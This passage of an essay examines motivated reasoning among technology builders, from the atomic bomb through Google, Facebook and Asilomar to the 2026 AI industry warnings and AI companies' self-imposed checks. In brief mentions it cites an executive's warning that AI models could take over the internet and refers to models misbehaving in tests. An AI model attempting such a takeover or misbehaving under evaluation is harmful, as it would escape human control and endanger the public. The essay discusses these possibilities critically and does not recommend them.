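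Teller then gave several arguments for doing nothing. He thought no agreement could outlaw any one weapon, so the only hope was to get rid of war itself. People would have to learn how terrible the next war would be, and for that purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He also argued that scientists should not have a say in how the bomb was used just because they happened to have built it.

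These arguments don't fit together well. If scientists should have no say, Teller had no more right to suggest that combat might be the best use than Szilard had to oppose it. Each argument also let Teller continue work he had taken up because it interested him, as we would expect if he wanted to continue and looked for reasons afterwards. But he also asked Szilard to show the letter to two colleagues who disagreed with him, and wanted their advice on whether it was "a crime to continue to work", which suggests he wanted more than reassurance.

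In one transcript of the letter, Teller says he would "quit working" if Szilard's moral objections convinced him. The historian Alex Wellerstein's transcript has "keep working" instead. "Quit" fits better with the sentences before it, in which Teller says a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.

*Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that Teller later sometimes said he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which the letter contradicts. He also told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in. He did send Oppenheimer a copy of the letter, with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, which gives this account some support. But in the letter he presented the decision as his own.

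Oppenheimer didn't apply the same rule to himself. A month earlier he had served on a panel of four scientists who told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Unlike Teller, the panel had been asked for its opinion by the government, and it did say that scientists had no special competence to decide. Yet Oppenheimer testified that the panel's members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because someone had told them so. If ignorance was a good reason for Teller to stay silent, the panel shouldn't have made a recommendation either.

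#### "Technically sweet"

At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. "That is the way it was with the atomic bomb," he said.

Oppenheimer was mainly explaining what had happened with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one. He and most of the other members present also signed a statement saying that the United States could set an example and put some limits on total war by not building it. Then, in 1951, Teller found a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that the new programme was so sweet technically "that you could not argue about that", and that the only remaining issue was the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the weapon.

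Taken at face value, this means that an elegant design overcame a moral objection, although the bomb would kill just as many people. But feasibility can also change the moral argument. If the United States could build a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union probably could too. Oppenheimer said that if he had known earlier what he later learned about the technology, he would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. This is a version of the replacement argument, and it doesn't depend on the design's elegance.

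He also had a strong reason to stress his enthusiasm in 1954, because his accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. That makes the remark less reliable as a confession, though it agrees with what Rotblat and Bethe said about Los Alamos.

Bethe's own change of mind is the clearest example in the transcript of someone continuing the work after his original reason for joining had gone. In 1949 he refused Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb, after he and a friend agreed that even the winners of a war fought with it would lose the world they wanted to preserve. He joined in 1950, after the Korean War broke out, and testified that his main motive was to prove the weapon impossible. When Teller's discovery ended that hope, Bethe concluded that if the bomb was possible, the United States should have it first. He spent eight months of 1952 at Los Alamos, during a critical period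 before the first full-scale test.

Bethe began work on the bomb hoping it would fail, but continued in order to make it succeed. This looks like rationalisation, but it didn't leave him sure that he was right, as motivated reasoning usually does. He told the hearing, "I still feel that maybe I have done the wrong thing".

### Google's warning about advertising

As doctoral students at Stanford, Google's founders warned about the business that later made them rich. Brin and Page (1998) wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have difficulty justifying that result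 to the companies paying it.

They worried most about bias that nobody would notice. They had found that a major search engine did not return an airline's home page for a search on the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. With a better search engine, the airline would not have needed the advertisement, and the search company might have earned less. Because even experts find it hard to judge search engines, they added, the market would probably tolerate small distortions. They concluded that it was crucial to have a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm".

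Within months, Brin and Page had founded Google. It started selling advertisements beside its search results in 2000, and by the time it went public in 2004, ads brought in nearly all its revenue. Google had become the main way many people found information, which gave its founders a fortune and the power to decide what people saw first.

The founders' reasoning had changed too. In a 2004 letter to prospective shareholders, they wrote that Google's results were "unbiased and objective", that nobody could pay to appear in them, and that Google clearly labelled its advertisements. This did answer part of their earlier warning. In 1998 they had criticised the search engine OpenText for reportedly selling places at the top of its results, which Google did not do. They had also accepted that some advertising would always be useful, for instance to announce something new.

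But labels don't remove the incentive in the airline example. A company that earns money when people click on advertisements can still gain from making its free results slightly worse. *For What It's Worth* (Battelle, January 2007) reprinted the warning and noted the "increasing creep in the number of ads" in Google's results. In 2019 Google's head of search, Ben Gomes, wrote in an email that his team was "getting too involved with ads for the good of the product and company". The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

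Gomes's email shows that someone senior still saw the problem 21 years later. It doesn't show that the results had become biased, and more advertisements don't necessarily mean worse results. Advertising also let billions of people search for free, which an academic search engine might never have managed. Brin and Page may have changed their minds because they had found a better kind of advertising, but they needed revenue at the time, and they had said that even experts would find the question hard to judge.

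### Facebook and growth as its own reason

Facebook, whose stated mission was to make the world "more open and connected", had about 1.7 billion monthly users by mid-2016. That June, Andrew Bosworth, one of its vice presidents, posted a memo to staff called "The Ugly", which BuzzFeed News published in March 2018. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might save someone close to suicide, but might also lead to a death by exposing someone to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack. "And still we connect people", he wrote, adding that anything that let Facebook connect more people more often was "*de facto* good".

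Evidence can undermine most reasons for building something. Gatling's reason failed when armies didn't shrink, and the fear of a German bomb stopped being a reason when Germany gave up on building one. No evidence could undermine the reason in Bosworth's memo, because he counted growth as good even if it killed someone. He used this reason to defend particular tactics, including what he called "questionable contact importing practices", by which Facebook collected details of the people its users knew.

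When the memo became public, Bosworth said that he didn't agree with it, hadn't agreed even when he wrote it, and had wanted to provoke a discussion. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it and had "never believed the ends justify the means". He added that Facebook had changed its mission the year before because connecting people wasn't enough by itself.

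If Bosworth was telling the truth, the memo is poor evidence of what he believed, and it isn't motivated reasoning. Managers do sometimes write extreme things to start an argument. But he disowned the memo when it had become very embarrassing, soon after news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook did use the tactics he listed, so even if nobody there believed his argument, the company still needed some other justification for them.

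Facebook changed its conduct to some extent. In January 2018 it altered its news feed to favour posts from friends and family, and Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the new system was rewarding outrage. According to the newspaper, Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce how much people interacted on Facebook. The company replied that political divisions had been growing long before it existed. By the *Journal*'s account, Facebook's stated reason changed more than its priorities did, though the newspaper was relying on documents that a critic of the company had chosen to leak.

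### Biologists who paused

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed one of the main techniques and had a lot to gain from using it.

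About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

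The scientists acted in line with the reason they gave. They stopped because they didn't know how dangerous the work was, and loosened the rules as they found out. They also stopped before anyone had been hurt and before any government made them. This is good evidence that people with a stake in a technology can restrain themselves, at least for some months and if their competitors do the same.

Critics objected that the scientists had kept the decision for themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy called their effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. "They were making public policy", he said. "And they were making it in private." The organisers had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the meeting dealt mainly with laboratory safety, where biologists had the strongest claim to expertise.

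Cohen's and Boyer's universities applied to patent their technique in November 1974, during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. The pause may still have been sincere, but some of the people judging when the work was safe enough to resume stood to profit from it. They seem to have judged the danger correctly, but a group with the same interests could have made the same decision and been wrong.

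### How much these cases can prove

We can't judge from these five cases how often builders deceive themselves, because they aren't a fair sample of powerful technologies. People still tell Gatling's story because it is ironic, and Bosworth's memo became news because it was shocking. An inventor who correctly predicted that a machine would save lives makes a duller story, as does an engineer who quietly dropped a project when the reason for it lapsed. Secrecy can also hide such people, as it hid Rotblat's reason for leaving.

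A builder who carries on after their original reason lapses isn't necessarily reasoning badly, because they may have found a second reason that is sound. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a builder is reasoning badly, and that 80% of bad reasoners would carry on, compared with 40% of good ones. Learning that the builder carried on should then raise our suspicion to 67%. If 70% of good reasoners would find a sound second reason and carry on, it should rise only to 53%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they surely differ between a country at war and a company selling advertisements.

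Keeping a justification after its premise stops being true is therefore a warning sign of motivated reasoning, but it isn't proof. The same caution applies to OpenAI's founders, who first wanted to keep Google from controlling AGI, and to anyone who now gives China as the reason to keep building. It also applies to critics. Someone who still opposes an AI company after the danger they first objected to has passed may have found a better objection, or may not want to stop objecting.

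## How to tell motivated reasoning from a sound argument

People who want a conclusion to be true are sometimes right. A founder may badly want her new model to be safe, and it may be safe. Judging a claim solely by its origin is the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a book on bad arguments, explains that a claim's origin may be irrelevant to whether it is true. A common form of the mistake is to reject a claim because it benefits the person making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories' pollution is within the law. The industrialists benefit from that finding, but their studies may still be sound.

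The origin of a belief does matter when we decide how far to trust it and can't check it ourselves. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns against building superintelligence, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody can follow all the positions it considers, so we trust its moves because we understand how it finds them. Similarly, we should trust a belief less if an unreliable process produced it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) describes a theory that our ancestors survived better by sometimes mistaking a rustle in the leaves for an enemy than by missing a real one. If that is right, people will often sense a presence when nobody is there, so the feeling is poor evidence, even though somebody might be there.

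### What a stake should change

Suppose a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. An examiner with no stake in the result calls safe models safe 90% of the time and dangerous ones safe 20% of the time. If she says this model is safe, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 82%. An executive at the company calls safe models safe 95% of the time and dangerous ones safe 70% of the time. His assurance raises the chance from 50% to only 58%. It is still weak evidence of safety, so a listener would be wrong to take it as a sign of danger.

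If the executive instead says that the model is dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 86%, almost as high as if the examiner had said so (89%). The executive's statement is strong evidence because he rarely calls a safe model dangerous.

This arithmetic applies only to what people say. If the executive publishes tests that anyone can repeat, the results deserve the same weight no matter who ran the tests. A speaker's motive is therefore a reason to give their unsupported judgement less weight and to check their premises more closely, but not to ignore their argument.

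### Six tests

Six questions can help an outsider decide how much a stake has influenced a belief:

1. **Did the belief precede the stake?** If it did, the stake can't have created it, though it may have kept the person from changing their mind.
2. **Do informed people without the stake share it?** If they do, we don't need the stake to explain the belief. But they may have other biases.
3. **Did the reasons change while the conclusion stayed?** This is a warning sign, as it was with the earlier builders, but new facts can also supply good new reasons.
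4. **Does the speaker act on it when that is costly?** Costly action is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can still be wrong.
5. **Did the speaker record forecasts that others could score?** This is the only test that compares a belief with what later happened.
6. **Would the speaker accept the argument from a rival?** Brockman and Sutskever asked themselves something like this when they compared Musk's control of AGI with Hassabis's.

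The tests work only on one belief at a time, because the same person may have held one belief for decades and adopted another as soon as it became profitable.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote on September 6 that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later. Amodei then published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk responded favourably.

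Alexander lists three explanations that cynics gave for these warnings. One is that the warnings are hype, since an AI that could kill everyone must also be capable enough to do a company's paperwork. Another is that they distract from harms that are already happening. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. According to this explanation, the companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will trust only a few large firms with AI.

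These charges date back to at least 2023, when the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety "openly regulatory interference", as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts. By 2026 the companies also had more to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) points to their upcoming stock market listings and the US midterm elections. It also quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that talk of extinction was pushing aside present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people.

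Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

The first of these arguments is strong. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups of experts when superintelligence might arrive and what risks it would bring. So the companies didn't invent the danger to sell their products, but they could still have chosen a convenient moment to talk about an old and sincere fear. *Why the AI industry wants to be saved from itself* (2026), an article in The Express Tribune, observes that the alarm came just as the industry's business model, public support and technological lead were under pressure.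 The July signers gave another reason for the timing when they said the companies thought they might be close to automating AI research.

If the warnings were hype, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported the opposite in his resignation post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers toned down their words for the press. This is one man's account, and he was campaigning for a pause, but he had worked at both companies and had little reason to protect their reputations.

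The industry's critics also disagree about whether warnings about AI serve its interests. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose careers and shares depend on AI have a motive to deny that it is dangerous, because admitting it invites regulation. He compares them with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. If he is right, a warning from an AI executive deserves nearly as much weight as the admission in the example above, but it deserves much less if warnings attract investors. Each view may be right about some warnings. A vague remark about how powerful future models will be could help sales, while a detailed account of how the current model misbehaved would probably hurt them.

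### Whether the companies paid for their beliefs

In 2023 some researchers noted that several signers of letters calling for a pause ran AI companies and so could have paused on their own. Critics made the same point in 2026. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its models.

Rejecting advice because the adviser doesn't follow it is another fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a neighbour who recommends exercise but never takes any. Exercise is still good for you, and AI may still be dangerous even if every company that warns about it keeps building it. Their failure to stop is better evidence about whether they believe the warning than about whether it is true. A company could sincerely want everyone to slow down, though, but refuse to do so alone.

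The companies have since given something up. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that it had recently paused training its most advanced models. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are real but short for people who say that the alternative could be a catastrophe. Some individuals, such as Coxon, have given up more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI.

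### What researchers without a stake think

The best support for Alexander's claim about outside experts comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. The median was at least 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers in industry should give higher estimates than academics if they exaggerate the danger to promote their products, and lower ones if their salaries blind them to it. The medians don't clearly show either pattern, though people tend to answer in round numbers, which could hide some differences.

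AI Impacts has a stake of its own. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the organisation focuses on existential risk, and argues that asking researchers for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Dismissing the survey because of who ran it would be the genetic fallacy, but the objection is a good reason to check its methods. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety didn't produce that result. But only 15% of the researchers invited took part.

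O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable answers, mostly from people in universities and research organisations. They asked each researcher to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 9% who named misinformation. 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. This survey has weaknesses too. Its stated response rate of 7.6% includes people who started but didn't finish, and about 4% of those invited gave usable answers.

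The two surveys are compatible. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which they see every day. So Alexander is right that many independent researchers take the danger seriously, but "just as concerned" goes too far if it means they share the executives' priorities. Both surveys are more than two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

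The evidence is thinner on automated AI research, the subject of the July statement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more doubtful than researchers at frontier AI companies that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may have known more, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations. The sample was also likely to include worried people, since ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations and contacts, some from an AI safety training programme.

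Academics have reputations to protect too. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, says the field became wary of bold predictions after earlier ones failed and damaged its reputation. An academic may therefore play down a danger that an executive emphasizes. The paper adds that AI is now capable enough that worrying about it requires little speculation.

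Choosing whom to ask can change the answer more than any of these biases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average before it began, compared with an average of 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI catastrophe are unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

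### Scoring the forecasts

Few of these beliefs have faced the fifth test. One exception concerns how fast AI improves. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only a 30% chance. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

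A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The confident experts score (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, and the doubtful ones score (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49. One question isn't enough to show who forecasts well, but the companies' staff, who expect rapid progress, were closer to the result on this one.

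Forecasts of danger are harder to score than forecasts of ability. Legum quotes Amodei's September warning that within six to 12 months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". By September 2027 we should know whether any model has tried. If none has, Amodei could say that models were capable of it but well behaved, or that companies slowed down in time. A more useful forecast would name a test, a date by which a model will pass it, and the probability of that happening, so that everyone could tell if Amodei was wrong.

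### "AI is dangerous" and "we should build it"

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the concern of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is genuine but still concludes that he shouldn't set the pace. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt testing and auditing that it already has. He thinks an industry that shapes its own rules will end up with rules that suit it, however good its leaders' intentions are.

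Proving that Amodei is sincere doesn't answer this argument. Ordinary self-serving bias can easily lead a sincere person to think that the fairest rules are the ones their own company already follows, so regulatory capture can happen without anyone planning it.

Karpf overstates parts of the case. He says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself, but also that Amodei wants the government to make testing compulsory, which is a different policy. A limit on the speed of development would also restrict the company in front, but it might keep that company in front. The support of Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, doesn't settle whether the proposal is self-serving, because all three could gain from rules that keep out newcomers.

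Most of Alexander's evidence is about whether company leaders really believe that AI is dangerous, not whether they reasoned fairly when they decided that they should be the ones to build it. If anything, believing that AI is dangerous makes that decision harder to justify.

The second belief does much worse on the tests. Amodei seems to have come to it years after he began to fear AI. The surveys of independent researchers didn't ask whether Anthropic or OpenAI should exist, so we don't know how many would agree. The rival cited to justify building has changed from Google to China. Acting on the belief has made the founders rich, so their persistence doesn't prove they are sincere. None of them has published a scored record of predictions about how much safer their company would make its rivals.

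The sixth test is less clear-cut, since a founder who says "we should build it because we are more careful" can consistently reject the same argument from a less careful rival. But most founders think they are more careful than their rivals, so the claim has to rest on evidence outsiders can examine, such as how often each company's models misbehave in the same independent tests.

The founders' confidence that Anthropic and OpenAI should exist therefore deserves little weight by itself, and we should judge the replacement argument on its premises. None of this proves that the companies should not exist.

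Stakes seem to affect other opinions in the industry too. In early results from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were more likely than the public to want companies to get explicit permission first. The gap between industry and the public is small, and researchers who dislike such training may avoid industry jobs.

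### Testing the critics

Susan Stebbing, a philosopher quoted in the textbook chapter *Part Three*, warned that people who think of fallacies as deceptions tend to look for them only in other people's arguments. Many critics of the autumn warnings had stakes as obvious as Amodei's. David Sacks, who blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down, is a venture capitalist and an adviser to President Trump. China, the country American companies most want to stay ahead of, called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. These stakes don't make their criticisms wrong. The Chinese complaint has some basis, because Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation.

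Alexander mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and isn't worried about AI, runs a $3 billion AI company. This encourages readers to discount LeCun's opinion because of his money, as cynics discount Amodei's. Many university researchers who own no AI company also rank extinction low among their worries, so we don't need LeCun's stake to explain his view. Alexander isn't neutral either, since he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, whose sacrifice he cites as evidence.

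Campaigners can protect a belief by disqualifying everyone who disagrees. According to a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, while LeCun puts it below 0.01%. Yampolskiy says that some people doubt the danger because they lack expertise in AI, and that most AI experts have the wrong expertise because they don't study safety. That leaves mainly safety researchers, most of whom chose the field because they were already worried. He is right that building AI and making it safe are different skills, but the same test would let any field dismiss outside criticism, even an unsound field such as astrology.

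Writers who criticise technology companies have readers who expect criticism. Karpf has spent years criticising chief executives' manifestos, so his concession that Amodei is sincere was probably hard for him to make, which makes it more believable.

Critics can also make forecasts. A critic who thought Amodei was warning about AI to help Anthropic's stock market listing could have predicted that he would stop once the shares were trading. They began trading on November 19, and on November 30 he published a second essay calling for a slower pace. This is some evidence against the charge, though a listed company still cares about its share price.

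## Checks that AI companies place on themselves

A founder who suspects that her stake has affected her judgement can argue against herself before she decides, disclose her conflict of interest, let someone else overrule her, or make a promise that would be embarrassing to break. AI companies have tried versions of most of these checks. Each targets a different bias, and the company that set it up can usually remove it.

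| Check | Bias it targets | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the weaknesses of one's own case | Overlooking unwelcome evidence | Anyone who does it carelessly |
| Disclosing a conflict of interest | Listeners' failure to allow for the speaker's stake | The speaker, by exaggerating more |
| Directors or trustees without shares | Executives' and investors' wish for profit | Shareholders, or staff who threaten to leave |
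| A promise to pause | Lowering a standard once it becomes costly | The company |
| Rules telling a model to refuse | Leaders' belief that power is safe in their hands | The company, by retraining the model |
| Freedom to disagree | Reluctance to give or hear bad news | Managers |

### Arguing against oneself

The mock lawsuit over the motorcycle collision also produced the most encouraging result on reducing self-serving bias. After their MBA students had read the file, Babcock and colleagues gave half of them a short note explaining that people in disputes often don't think carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and asking them to write those weaknesses down. One of the 23 pairs given the note failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs without it. The gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from $21,783 to $4,676, which is statistically indistinguishable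 from zero, and their legal costs halved.

Writing the list seems to matter more than hearing about the bias. The same researchers had found that merely telling mock litigants about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. Spamann reminded law students that predicting a ruling requires a more neutral view than arguing for one, but they remained just as biased.

Psychologists call the general method "considering the opposite". Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it in 1984 on people who were reading studies about the death penalty. Asking them to be objective didn't reduce their bias, but it disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had supported the other side. Before the founder with ten test reports rejects an alarming one because of a flaw, she could check whether the reassuring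 ones have the same flaw.

The 1997 result may overstate the effect of listing weaknesses, though. Motorcyclists also read in the note that judges often award less than they expect, and drivers read that judges often award more, so players may have moved their guesses in the direction it suggested. When 468 law students later did a similar exercise online, as lawyers for the two sides, listing weaknesses removed the gap in their predicted awards. But it hardly changed their views of what settlement would be fair, which were $16,351 apart without the list and $15,684 apart with it. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, tried several methods on 166 people acting as legal advisers, including asking them to consider the other side's perspective. These reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

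If the fairness result is right, this method may help a founder forecast whether a model will misbehave, but it may do little to change her view that her company deserves to control it. She could also list three trivial weaknesses and feel that she has been thorough. The exercise would probably work better if someone who disagreed with her wrote the list, or if she had to publish it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial version of this. Anthropic (2026) promised in February to publish one every three to six months, explaining how its models might cause harm and where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the whole industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version of the report with few or no redactions. Anthropic chooses these experts, though it says they must have no major conflicts of interest. Its models at the time did not yet require a review.

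### Admitting the conflict

Disclosure is meant to help listeners allow for a speaker's bias. It doesn't remove the bias, and it can make the speaker's advice worse.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Student advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each to student estimators, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for accuracy too, but paid others more if the estimator guessed too high. In one group, the researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to the estimator in a note in large bold type under the advice.

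The jars held $18.16 on average, according to Cain's dissertation. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Disclosure roughly doubled the bias, from $3.68 to $7.68 above what unconflicted advisers suggested. Estimators would have had to subtract another $4 to be as well off as before, and they didn't subtract enough.

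*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two possible reasons why advisers might mislead people more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that misleading someone is fairer after a warning, which is a form of moral licensing. In a follow-up, people judged misleading advice as less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was more mixed, since some advisers became more restrained after disclosure.

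Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a ferry experiment in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery that paid less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, they trusted him less, but 42% chose the lottery. Many didn't want to imply that he was biased or deprive him of his bonus.

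In other cases, disclosure makes a speaker seem more expert. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon, who diagnosed them with prostate cancer and said they could have surgery or radiation. When he admitted that as a surgeon he was biased towards surgery, 74% chose it, compared with 65% when he didn't. Government ministers might react similarly to an AI executive who admits to being uncomfortable with his own power. They may take the admission as proof of his honesty and follow his advice more closely when they should be checking it.

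Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Sah repeated a later experiment by Cain and colleagues on house prices and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosure. The effects on the people they advised were weak in the new data, but the two studies combined showed that disclosure cost those people money. But Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the favourable experiments because disclosure works best in those experiments when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

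According to *Nothing to Declare*, a paper on three experiments with real money, disclosing conflicts of interest can help if advisers are able to avoid them. AI executives can avoid only some of their conflicts. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, but he still had the power and standing that came with running it.

How people learn about a conflict of interest, and when they make their decision, also affect whether they follow bad advice. In one of the experiments that Sah reviews, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser told them about the conflict, but only 52% did when a third party told them. In another, the figure fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. A minister meeting an AI executive should therefore hear about the executive's stake from an official, and decide after the meeting.

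### Boards that can overrule the founders

Under OpenAI's original structure, the board of its nonprofit controlled the business and had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Only a minority of directors could hold shares in the company, and no shareholder could dismiss the board. The board could dismiss executives if money distorted their judgement.

The board used this power on November 17, 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped make the case for removing him. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was worried about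 leaks, and he didn't show it to Altman. He had also written a critical memo about Brockman.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

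The employees had a large stake in the outcome, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. But they also had good reasons to object, since the board had barely explained its decision and they could reasonably fear that OpenAI would fall apart. Some may have signed the letter because everyone around them was signing. The letter shows how much power the staff had, but it isn't clear evidence that money had biased them.

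Directors who held no shares could still judge unfairly. Altman had recently criticised one of them, Helen Toner, over a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, so she had a personal reason to distrust him. Sutskever testified that most of the evidence in his memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. He said the experience taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. If someone had first listed the memo's weaknesses, the directors might have built a stronger case or changed their minds.

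A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, which published only a summary. According to that summary, the board acted within its powers after losing trust in Altman, but his conduct did not require his removal, and the board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. So the crisis tested whether directors could dismiss a popular founder and make the decision last, which they couldn't, rather than whether they could stop a dangerous model.

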